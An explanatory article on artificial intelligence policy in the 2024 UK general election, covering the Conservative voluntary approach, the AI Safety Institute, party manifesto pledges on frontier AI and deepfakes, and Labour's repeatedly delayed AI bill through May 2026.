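# AI in the UK general election of 2024: what the parties promised and what became of it

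## British AI policy before the election was called

The United Kingdom held a general election on 4 July 2024, in which the Labour Party under Keir Starmer defeated the Conservative government of Rishi Sunak. Both parties wanted more artificial intelligence (AI) in the health service and supported a public body to test AI. They differed over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Labour wanted binding regulation of those companies, with legal duties that a regulator or court could enforce. The Conservatives relied on voluntary commitments, which a company can break without legal penalty, and thought legislation should come later.

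### Five principles and no new law

In March 2023 Sunak's government set out its approach in a white paper, the usual form in which British ministers present a policy before they legislate. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers decided against a new AI regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply, in their own fields, five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Ministers reasoned that risk depends on use. A chatbot poses little danger when it summarises a long article but may pose a lot when it gives medical advice.

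Ministers also chose not to put the principles "on a statutory footing initially", a phrase that recurs throughout the politics of 2024. Something has a statutory footing when an Act of Parliament sets out its existence, duties or powers, so that ministers cannot change them on their own. The five principles had no such backing, so a regulator that paid them little attention broke no law. The government expected to add a modest duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles, but it would drop this plan if regulators managed well without the duty.

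The King's Speech of November 2023, which opened the session of Parliament and listed the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill. On 13 December, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, questioned Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, about this (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He asked what harm a one-clause bill could do if it only required regulators to heed the government's own principles. Donelan answered that a bill on that aspect alone would be "very peculiar", that ministers had yet to decide what a wider law should contain, and that none would come in that session. She also argued that legislation would be too slow, because a law takes about a year to pass and the next models were due within six months. That is a fair reason to begin with an agreement, but it does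 not explain why the government could not have started on a bill at the same time.

### Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute

The principles covered how AI was used, while Sunak dealt directly with the companies over the models themselves. At London Tech Week in June 2023, he announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*). On 1 and 2 November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

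Two agreements came out of the summit, and press accounts have sometimes confused them. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about risks and co-operation. Ten countries and the EU endorsed the agreement on testing, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Its text is in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China did not endorse this agreement, although Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* listed China among the backers.

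Participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for dangers to national security, safety and society. The wording did not oblige any company to hand anything over. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders tested models "developed within their countries", but most of the companies were American. Britain's ability to test an American model before release therefore depended largely on the company's goodwill and on co-operation with the American government.

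Sunak presented the deal as an end to self-assessment by AI companies. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework," he said in the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, was less enthusiastic in the same release, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

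Ministers built the AI Safety Institute (AISI) out of an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, this put the taskforce on a "permanent footing". That footing was administrative: AISI was part of Donelan's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and no Act of Parliament had established it. A later minister could rename, redirect or close it without asking Parliament to change the law, and one did rename it in February 2025.

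The AI Safety Institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute (AISI) three jobs: to evaluate advanced models, to research safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public "on a voluntary basis". AISI had no power to make companies hand over their models. Ministers said it was "not a regulator", would not certify any model as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions about release.

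### If a company says no

Suppose a company plans to release a new model next month. AISI asks to test it first, and the company declines.

AISI cannot order the company to comply or delay the release. Ministers can remind the company of what it endorsed at Bletchley Park, ask its home government to press it to comply, or threaten publicity. The government's secrecy about testing weakened that last threat, because a refusal would have been hard for anyone outside government to spot. When Clark asked in the Commons on 17 April 2024 whether AISI had received access to forthcoming models, Donelan would not discuss particular models because the information was "highly commercially sensitive", as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records. In May, AISI published test results without naming the models or their developers, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to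 open San Francisco branch* reported.

Once the model is on sale, AISI can examine the public version, but too late to find a dangerous capability before the public has it. Existing regulators can act if someone's use of the model breaks, for example, data protection law. To compel the company, ministers need a new Act, which by Donelan's estimate takes about a year.

The voluntary arrangement produced some results quickly. Seven frontier companies published their safety policies before the summit because Donelan wrote and asked them to. AISI had begun testing by February 2024 and described "real engagement" from the leading companies on tests before release. Companies also had their own reasons to take part, since some tests, such as those of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. But a voluntary system cannot make a company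 keep its commitments once co-operation becomes burdensome, or bind a company that never made any.

A week after the summit, Matt Rodda, a Labour spokesman, asked Donelan how ministers would compel a new company to join the testing agreement, and what would happen if a company "does not want to co-operate any more". Donelan called the agreement "monumental" and repeated that the country did not have a year to wait for a law, but she named no mechanism for either case (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

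In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its February response to the white paper consultation, the UK government accepted that commercial incentives may not always match the public good, and that voluntary agreements would become much harder to run if more firms built powerful models. It said AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". It also outlined a British law that would cover the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems. Officials might identify those systems by the computing power used in training together with tests of what they can do.

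Ministers would not legislate yet, however, and they set demanding conditions for doing so. They would have to doubt that every relevant company would properly keep its voluntary promises, and find existing legal powers inadequate. They would also need a targeted measure that significantly reduced the risk without "unduly dampening innovation and competition". The conditions had no date or measurable trigger, so a refusal like the one imagined above would have been evidence for a law but would not have obliged anyone to propose one. The government did promise an update on new duties for developers by the end of 2024.

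### Labour's position

Peter Kyle, shadow technology secretary for the Labour opposition, set out his first detailed AI proposals on the day the Bletchley summit closed. A Labour government would require companies to report to it before training models above a certain level of capability, and to run safety tests under independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* also reported a requirement for strong information security. The duty to report was the largest departure from government policy, because officials would have learned of a model before it was trained, whereas Bletchley offered them at most a chance to examine one nearing release.

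The parties differed less than their rhetoric suggested. Sunak acknowledged the same day that binding rules would probably be necessary, LBC also reported. Kyle wanted them urgently, while Sunak wanted to see how the voluntary agreement worked first.

In February 2024 Kyle went further in a BBC interview quoted by Silicon UK. "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code," he said, so that companies would have to "release all of the test data" and tell the government what they were testing for. He cited social media, where he thought lawmakers had acted too late. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* described the plan as putting the Bletchley agreement on a statutory footing.

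Under such a code, the company that turned AISI away would still be legally required to give the government the results of its own tests. It is less clear whether it would also have to hand over the model, because "independent oversight" could mean that AISI runs its own tests or only that an outsider checks the company's. Neither LBC nor Silicon UK reported a figure for the capability threshold or a penalty for ignoring it.

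The phrase "statutory footing" is also ambiguous. It can mean that Parliament places duties on companies, as Kyle's code would have done, or that it writes AISI into law, as Kyle offered in a campaign speech on 12 June. Writing AISI into law would prevent a minister from abolishing it, but would give it a right to see models only if Parliament included that power in the Act.

### The Conservative reply and the reports of a draft law

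Andrew Griffith, the science minister, answered Kyle's February proposal by saying that Labour did "not have a plan" for balancing safety and growth. Donelan made a similar argument in the Commons on 21 February. Kyle told her that the government's own paper said all countries would need "mandatory reporting of frontier AI", and asked why she was waiting for a Labour government to act. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records her reply that she would "not take any lectures from the Opposition", because the government had a plan that was working. Kyle had slightly overstated the paper, in which ministers predicted that all countries would need "some mandatory measures" and mentioned reporting as an example that the United States was exploring.

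On 17 April, the Labour MP Chris Elmore accused the government of acting too slowly on the most advanced models. Donelan called this "absolute tosh", saying that Britain had led the world on AI safety and that she would not produce "out-of-date legislation as a gimmick". When Nia Griffith, also Labour, asked for a timetable, Donelan told her that she was confusing regulation with legislation. Donelan said that Britain already had plenty of regulation through its existing regulators and that "we will legislate" once the government could get the law right, but she gave no date. Regulation and legislation are different, but the government had conceded in its February response that many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules on the developers of the most powerful models, and Elmore had asked about those developers.

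Two days earlier, the press had reported that work on a law was under way. The *Financial Times* reported it first, citing two people briefed on the plans, according to ITPro's *UK AI regulation*. One of them said that developers might have to share their algorithms with the government and show evidence of safety testing. Bloomberg followed with a story also published as The Star's *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models* (2024). Its unnamed sources said that DSIT officials were in the "early stages" of devising legislation, that no bill was imminent, and that even a consultation would probably wait until after an AI summit in France in late 2024 or early 2025.

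Some of the coverage went beyond what the government had said on the record. City AM's *UK government set to speed up regulation of AI models* reported that a law would probably limit the production of large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. Sunak's spokesman said only that Britain was in no rush and that all countries would eventually need "some form of AI legislation", which was already government policy. The reports are believable, since officials had promised in February to work on this question, but they describe preparatory work inside a department. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Is the UK rethinking its approach to regulating AI* judged draft legislation to be "a long way off", with an election likely in the autumn.

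### Seoul, 21 and 22 May 2024

On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea opened the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit, and sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which had all been part of the Bletchley testing agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also listed IBM, Cohere, Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai is a Chinese developer, and the Bletchley testing agreement had included none.

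The companies promised more than they had in November. A UK government press release listed accountable governance, openness about their approach to safety, and a pledge not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework, explaining how they would measure the risks of their models, would do so before the French summit. People could now compare a company's conduct with its own framework, which put some pressure on it to keep its word, but it still faced no legal penalty for breaking it.

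The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement on 22 May. Later that day, after the summit had closed, Sunak called a general election for 4 July. His government had not published an AI bill or the update it had promised on duties for frontier developers.

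## What the parties promised, and how AI was used in the campaign

### What Parliament left unfinished

Sunak called the election on 22 May, which left Parliament two days to finish its business. Any bill that had not passed by the end of 24 May was lost and would have to start again in the next Parliament. Three of the lost bills concerned AI.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 without the government's backing. The bill had its third reading in the House of Lords on 10 May 2024 and was due to go to the Commons, according to *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024), a comparison of the manifestos by the law firm CMS. It would have created an AI authority to ensure that existing regulators took account of AI. Anyone training an AI system would have had to give the authority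 a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and confirm that they had informed consent. Without the election, the Commons would probably have debated the bill but not passed it, because bills of this kind seldom become law without government support.

The Criminal Justice Bill was the government's own, and its loss mattered more. In April ministers had said they would use it to criminalise creating a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent in England and Wales. A deepfake is an image, sound or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent was already an offence. The government also lost its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have relaxed the limits on organisations making decisions by computer alone.

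On 28 May, with Parliament no longer sitting, the Commons science committee published its final report on the governance of AI. The committee asked the next government to be ready to legislate if existing regulators, laws and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It said the £10 million ministers had given regulators to prepare for AI was too little. CMS noted that the committee also wanted ministers to broker a copyright settlement, including a licensing framework for the works companies use to train their models.

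The committee's most pointed request was that the next government name any company that had refused to let AISI test its models before release, and publish the company's reasons. Members were worried by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute this access. Ministers could have named the companies without a new law, and doing so would have ended the secrecy that let developers refuse with little consequence.

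### Labour's pledge on the most powerful models

The Labour Party's manifesto, *Change* (2024), which Starmer launched on 13 June, dealt with frontier AI in half a sentence, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The other half promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Both promises were on page 35, under "Driving innovation" in the chapter on economic growth, rather than in the chapter that covered national security.

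"Binding regulation" ruled out relying on voluntary commitments alone, but it could still require very little. For the company in the previous section that turns AISI away a month before releasing a model, it could mean only having to publish a safety policy and follow it. A stronger law would make the company hand over its test results. An even stronger law would make it hand over the model and wait for permission to release it, and only this law would let the government stop the release.

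The day after the vote, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, predicted that Labour would take one of the weaker options and formalise the promises companies had made in Seoul. Companies would have to write and follow safety frameworks and test for dangerous capabilities, presumably with AISI. Transformer also expected companies to "lobby like hell" to weaken any such law.

The words "handful of companies" limited the pledge to developers. Hospitals using AI to read scans, or employers using it to sift job applications, would remain under existing regulators and law. CMS concluded that Labour was not proposing to abandon the Conservatives' sector-by-sector approach completely, although Starmer had recently spoken of an overarching regulatory framework. The firm also thought the pledge resembled the binding requirements that Sunak's government had outlined in February.

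It was unclear how many companies "a handful" meant. The Bletchley testing agreement listed ten, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, and sixteen signed the commitments in Seoul. Most were based abroad, so Parliament would also have to decide when British law applied to a foreign developer, for example when it sold a model in Britain or merely let people there use it.

"Most powerful" is a relative term, and a law needs a test that a company can apply to its own model. The test could be the computing power used in training, the model's measured abilities, or both, as officials had suggested in February. A fixed amount of computing power is easy to check, but the handful of companies that exceed it would grow as chips improve. If the law instead covered only the few leading models of the day, a model could fall outside it because a rival had overtaken it, even though it was just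 as dangerous as before.

Labour gave no threshold or date, and did not say what companies would have to do, who would enforce the rules or what the penalty would be. Although manifestos are often vague, Labour's was precise where the party had settled its plans, as with its promise of employment legislation within 100 days. Its tables of costs included nothing for regulating AI. Labour said that policies missing from the tables would have no cost or would draw on existing budgets, which left open how a regulator would pay for staff able to examine frontier models.

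### Kyle's speech the day before

Peter Kyle had been more specific at London Tech Week on 12 June, when he said Labour would keep AISI and "put it on a statutory footing" (Davies, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*, The National). He also promised a law requiring frontier companies "to release their safety data". Krupa (2024), in *UK Labour government would legislate for AI rules, lawmaker says*, also reported that Labour would move from voluntary codes to legislation.

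Labour's manifesto omits the first of these promises and does not mention AISI in its roughly 130 pages. It uses the phrase "statutory footing" for a proposed Industrial Strategy Council, which would advise ministers on the economy. The manifesto also omits the promise to legislate for the release of safety data, although a government could include such a duty in its binding regulation.

This difference mattered because, by constitutional convention, the House of Lords does not vote down a bill that carries out a promise in the governing party's manifesto. A bill to regulate frontier developers would have that protection, while a separate bill to establish AISI in law would have a weaker claim to it. Voters, journalists and MPs also judge a government against its manifesto, and Labour could carry out everything on page 35 without changing AISI.

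Kyle presented the law as a way to preserve what companies had already agreed to. "We don't seek to disrupt the voluntary code," he said, according to Davies. Legislation would maintain the code's standards and make clear to any new company that it had to meet them. This would have fixed a weakness in the Bletchley agreement, but it would also have let the existing companies' own promises set the legal standard. Neither Davies nor Krupa reported Kyle repeating his November 2023 proposal that companies should notify the government before training a powerful model.

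He did not say whether to "release" safety data meant publishing it or giving it privately to the government. Outside researchers could check a company's claims only if it published the data, but a government would not want to make public a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon.

Most of the speech was about growth. Kyle cited a scenario from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, in which widespread use of AI raised productivity by £75 billion by the fifth year. He found it "staggering" that the government had "left it on the table". He also promised to keep DSIT, which would prepare the law to restrain the most powerful AI developers while also encouraging businesses to adopt the technology.

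### Labour's other promises on AI

Labour's pledge to ban sexually explicit deepfakes revived a proposed offence that had lapsed with the Criminal Justice Bill. The main parties largely agreed on the ban, and Labour could use work that officials had already done. The pledge covered only the creation of such images and did not define the offence. A bill would still have to specify, for instance, whether prosecutors must prove that the maker intended to cause distress.

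Labour also promised a Regulatory Innovation Office, which would bring together existing functions across government. The office would help regulators update their rules, approve new products faster and co-ordinate on issues that crossed their boundaries. CMS compared it to the central function that the Conservatives had set up to support regulators. Labour gave the office no role in policing frontier developers, although its pledge on those developers appeared in the same paragraph.

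Labour made two further pledges, on data and data centres. A National Data Library would combine existing research programmes and support public services that rely on data, with "strong safeguards". Davies noted that Kyle did not say what it would cost. Labour would also remove planning barriers to new data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI models. BusinessCloud reported a plan, not in the manifesto, to class data centres as nationally significant infrastructure, alongside airports and power plants, so that developers could bypass local councils. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* explained how both pledges could help the AI sector, which needs computing capacity as well as data for training.

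Labour planned to double the number of CT and MRI scanners in the NHS, and said that modern scanners with built-in AI find smaller tumours. The scanners would cost £250 million in 2028–29 and were the item in the party's costings most closely related to AI.

### The Conservatives' record and their silence on legislation

Sunak had published the Conservative manifesto on 11 June. It compared AI to the steam engine and electricity and described Britain as "already leading global work on AI safety". The largest sum was more than £1.5 billion for large-scale computing clusters, which would support AI in general and research into its safe use. The party promised to "continue" this investment. Davies pointed out that Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, had already announced the money in his autumn statement of 2023.

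The Conservatives also promised to double the number of digital and AI experts in the civil service, while cutting the service overall to its pre-pandemic size. They wanted the NHS to adopt new medical technology faster and to use AI to give doctors and nurses more time with patients. They said creators would be "properly protected and remunerated for their work", but did not say how. Ministers had still not published the copyright proposals they had promised in February.

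CMS found nothing in the Conservative manifesto to indicate whether the party would keep its existing approach to AI regulation or legislate. In February the Conservatives had written that every country would eventually need an AI law, but they left this out of the June manifesto. The lawyer Emma Woollcott called their statement "vaguer" than Labour's (Fitzmaurice, 2024, *Labour lays out its manifesto promises for UK tech*).

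The party promised to put its guidance on banning mobile phones in schools on a statutory footing, which it had declined to do initially for its five AI principles.

Labour was the only party to promise binding rules for frontier developers in its manifesto. The Conservatives did not state in theirs that they would continue the voluntary system, so voters had to infer this from the party's record.

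### The other parties

The smaller parties paid more attention to how people and organisations use AI than to frontier AI companies. The table draws on CMS for the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and Reform UK, and on *A Future Made in Scotland* for the Scottish National Party (SNP), which stood only in Scotland. The launch dates come from UCREL's *Wmatrix corpus analysis of UK General Election Manifestos* (2024), compiled at Lancaster University.

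| Party | Manifesto launched | Regulation of AI | Other AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 10 June | A "clear, workable and well-resourced" framework across all sectors | Halt facial recognition surveillance; seek common international standards for testing and audit |
| Green Party | 12 June | A precautionary approach, in line with Europe and UNESCO | Protect workers' rights and creators' intellectual property |
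| Reform UK | 17 June | No mention of AI | None |
| SNP | 19 June | No AI law | Prioritise research and investment; use AI in public services in an "open, ethical and transparent" way |

The Liberal Democrats and the Greens would have regulated more uses of AI than Labour. Of the five parties CMS compared, only the Greens proposed aligning with Europe, where the EU's AI Act was about to come into force. The Liberal Democrats wanted Britain to join the Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which the EU and the United States discussed technology policy. CMS thought it was unclear whether the party's framework would build on the 2023 white paper or replace it.

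### Was a bill ready?

Politico had reported that an AI bill was unlikely to feature in Labour's first King's Speech, but also, in a separate report, that civil servants at DSIT had already begun drafting legislation for the party. Transformer repeated both reports the day after the election and judged the timing unclear.

Both reports could be true. Officials often prepare for a likely change of government, and those at DSIT had been working on possible rules for frontier developers since at least the spring. But a department can draft a bill for months without getting it into the King's Speech, because ministers must first settle whom it covers and what it requires, and then secure time in Parliament that other departments want for their own bills.

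Labour also relied on outsiders. Transformer reported that Kirsty Innes of Labour Together, a think tank close to Starmer, was "effectively writing the party's AI policy". Faculty AI, a British company that sells AI services, had lent Kyle's office a member of staff to work on the subject. Opposition parties have few researchers and often borrow them, but here an AI company was helping to shape policy on its own industry.

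### Deepfakes in the campaign

Before the election, many politicians and researchers feared that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale. In September 2024, Sam Stockwell of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute published *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*. The paper reports 16 confirmed cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the British campaign, and 11 in that summer's European Parliament and French elections combined.

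A count of this kind misses fakes that nobody detected, clips that spread in private messaging groups, and clips that reached few people but perhaps decisive voters in a close constituency. It also gives a parody the same weight as a serious attempt to deceive. Stockwell found no evidence that AI content had changed the result, but nobody can observe how a person would have voted without seeing a particular clip. The finding is strong evidence against the predicted flood of viral fakes, but weaker evidence that the fakes had no effect on anyone.

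CETaS was more concerned about other harms. Some deepfakes provoked online abuse of the politicians they depicted. People also struggled to tell whether genuine material was real, which makes it easier for politicians to dismiss damaging footage of themselves as fake.

In June a doctored clip from the BBC programme *Politics Live* made Labour's health spokesman, Wes Streeting, appear to call the veteran Labour MP Diane Abbott a "silly woman". The clip came out soon after a bitter dispute over whether the party would let Abbott stand again, so the insult was believable. The BBC traced it to a small network of accounts on X that made and shared doctored videos of politicians. Members also posted replies that treated the fakes as real.

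Neither main party's AI pledges would have done much about this clip. The proposed deepfake ban covered sexual images, and rules for frontier developers would not necessarily apply to someone altering a few seconds of audio with a cheap tool.

### AI Steve

In Brighton Pavilion, the businessman Steve Endacott stood as an independent under the name AI Steve. Voters could discuss policy at any hour with an AI version of him. Endacott, who chaired the AI company Neural Voice, planned to turn these conversations into policies, ask local volunteers to approve them, and vote in Parliament as the volunteers directed. Endacott himself was the candidate and would have been the MP, since only a person can stand for election.

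He received 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total, and the Green candidate, Siân Berry, won the seat. The candidacy attracted reporters from around the world, but it was also publicity for a company that sold AI voices. The result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI in government, because independents without a local following usually do badly.

### The result

There is little sign that AI policy affected how people voted. Health, the economy and immigration led YouGov's regular poll on the most important issues facing the country, but YouGov did not offer AI as an answer, so the poll could not have detected much concern about it. People may well have favoured stricter rules for AI companies but based their votes on hospital waiting lists or the cost of living.

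On 4 July Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons with about 34% of the vote, and the Conservatives fell to 121. Donelan lost her seat, and Kyle was expected to take over her department the next day. Labour now had enough MPs to pass an AI bill through the Commons on its own.

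## The promises under Keir Starmer, July 2024 to mid-2026

### Two promises in nine days

Starmer appointed Peter Kyle, who had drawn up Labour's AI proposals in opposition, to run DSIT, which made him responsible for carrying them out. On 17 July 2024 King Charles read the new government's first King's Speech. The text, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), has one sentence on AI, which says the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" so that developers of the most powerful AI models would have duties to meet.

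This was weaker than the manifesto, which had promised to introduce binding regulation, not merely to seek it. The programme had more than 35 bills, but on AI the government "stopped short of proposing any specific laws", as Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) put it. The AI law had no title and no place in the session. The official text names many planned bills in brackets, including the Employment Rights Bill in the sentence just before the one on AI, but names none for AI. That omission proves little by itself, because the speech also doesn't name the data and cyber security bills, which Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* picked out and which did have titles and a place in the session.

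Kyle went further in a written statement on 26 July, reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). He wrote that the legislation "will place the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing" and give it "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI over the longer term".

The King's Speech dealt with duties on companies and did not mention AISI, though people often confuse the two texts and credit it with a promise about the institute. Kyle added that promise, which he had made in his June speech but the manifesto had left out. He also told Parliament that the King's Speech had set out an "intention to legislate", which was firmer than the King's wording. Neither text gave AISI a right to examine a model.

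### What the narrow bill would have required

Kyle described a narrow law that would apply to the few developers of the most powerful models and create no new rules for people using AI. It would concentrate on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", which may have meant that it would not cover models already on sale.

Ministers never published a draft of the bill, so the other details come from press reports and Kyle's remarks. The *Guardian* reported that the bill would have made companies hand over large language models to AISI for testing. At a *Financial Times* conference in November 2024, Kyle said it would make the existing voluntary agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from ministers.

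Under the Guardian's version, a company that refused AISI access to a model a month before its release would break the law. Under Kyle's version, the company might comply by following its own safety framework, without AISI seeing the model. Neither version, as described, would let anyone stop the release.

### A consultation that was always about to start

In July 2024 Kyle promised to consult on the proposals "shortly". The government next set out its position on 10 January 2025, when its reply to the Commons science committee's May 2024 report was published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). Nearly six months after Kyle's promise, ministers again planned to consult shortly, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

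The reply again promised binding duties for AI companies and a law to put AISI on a statutory footing, but it did not connect those duties to AISI. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the law would strengthen AISI's part in leading "voluntary collaboration with AI developers".

The committee had also asked the government to name the models that AISI had been unable to examine and explain why. Whittaker's *Governance of AI* records that ministers declined. They said that AISI worked with several developers and that many of the details were commercially sensitive. Michelle Donelan had given the same answer in April 2024. By keeping this information secret, Labour gave up the main pressure it could put on a reluctant company while it had no law to compel one.

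For AI in general, the reply kept the Conservatives' reliance on existing regulators, and even the phrase "pro-innovation approach" from the title of the 2023 white paper.

On 13 January, three days after the reply, ministers published their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Whittaker noted that the response also scheduled the consultation for spring 2025.

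Spring passed without one. A parliamentarian who asked Kyle in a written question when he would publish it received a general statement about working "proactively with regulators", and complained about the reply in an article for PoliticsHome. When Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation. Kyle had announced the AI law in the same July 2024 statement as Clifford's plan, which within six months had become a list of actions with timings.

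The delay did not reflect public hostility to regulation. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* cited YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator and 90% wanted companies to get approval before training frontier models. People readily agree with such proposals in a survey that mentions no drawbacks, and the election had given little sign that they voted on AI, but ministers who wanted to legislate had no reason to fear losing votes.

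### AISI loses the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

He did not need an Act of Parliament to do this, because AISI still lacked the permanent legal remit he had promised it seven months earlier. A peer told the House of Lords on 8 January 2026 that the government had "inexplicably renamed" AISI and was "muddling two distinct concepts", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). Security usually means protection against someone who intends harm, while safety also covers accidents and systems that escape their operators' control.

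The practical effect seems to have been smaller than the critics feared. AISI kept testing frontier models, and in November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still described it in *Guardrails for growth* as an internationally recognised centre for testing and research.

### Waiting for Washington

Later that February the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had put off the AI bill because they wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The sources had expected to see the bill before Christmas. This explanation fits the events of the Paris AI summit earlier that month, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation and both Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration. But it rests on unnamed sources, and ministers did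 not give this reason in the January documents, where they were still promising to consult.

There is a serious case for it. AISI depended on the goodwill of mainly American companies, and a quarrel with Washington could have put its access to their unreleased models at risk. Ministers could also point to results. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month earlier the government had said, in another answer published by Westminster Brief, that AISI engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

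These successes cannot show what would happen if a company had a strong reason to refuse. The Commons business committee, most of whose members were Labour MPs, said in November 2026 that voluntary co-operation did not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action if AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

The peer who criticised the renaming also argued that Britain had fallen behind the EU, South Korea, Singapore and China. Singapore is a weak example, because its framework for AI governance is largely voluntary. The EU is a better one, because American companies already had to take its AI Act into account, so a British duty to submit models for testing would not have been the first foreign rule they faced. However, the EU is a far larger market, so a company would lose less by delaying a product in Britain.

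### A wider bill, with copyright in it

In June 2025 Kyle postponed the law again. Tech Monitor, summarising a Guardian report, wrote that he now wanted a broader bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament. That meant a delay of at least a year, since sources expected the next King's Speech in about May 2026.

Copyright was the most bitter dispute in British AI policy. In December 2024 ministers proposed letting AI companies train models on protected works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected, and in the first half of 2025 peers repeatedly amended the government's data bill to make companies disclose which works they had used. A separate bill on AI safety would have given the same peers another chance to add such amendments, so ministers had a tactical reason to settle their copyright policy first and then deal with both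 subjects together.

The subjects themselves gave them much less reason to combine the two. AISI can test whether a model helps with a cyber-attack without knowing who owned the text in its training data. By combining them, Kyle made a narrow measure, which he had called "highly targeted", wait for a copyright settlement that neither the creative industries nor the AI companies were close to accepting. Copyright also cannot explain the first year's delay, because the planned bill did not cover it until June 2025.

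The settlement had not come by March 2026, when the government reported on copyright and proposed to "continue monitoring" how other countries' transparency rules worked. Alastair Shaw of the law firm Hogan Lovells told the Law Gazette that he expected no copyright legislation before the end of 2026. Pinsent Masons' *The UK AI policy pivot signalled by new copyright reports* (2026) described a larger change, with ministers seemingly less interested in having companies train models in Britain and more interested in getting British businesses to build on models trained elsewhere. If so, the case for testing grew stronger, because a country that depends on foreign models has few other ways to learn what they can do.

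### The King's Speech of May 2026

The King opened a new session of Parliament on 13 May 2026. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) contains no AI bill and does not mention AI. The government's background notes, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), list 37 bills and draft bills, including measures on ticket touts and a levy on overnight visitors, so the session had room for small laws. In *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, Jones (2026) called the AI bill "conspicuously absent" and noted that Labour had repeatedly committed to one.

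The notes mention AI mainly under the Regulating for Growth Bill. This bill would let ministers create "sandboxes", supervised trials in which a company tests a new product while the government relaxes or suspends some existing rules. If a trial succeeded, ministers could quickly make the change permanent. The bill would also strengthen the duty of certain regulators to consider economic growth. In the notes, the government says the bill is "not about deregulation" and promises safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. The bill would remove obstacles for the many businesses that want to use AI, whereas the law proposed in July 2024 would have put new duties on a few developers.

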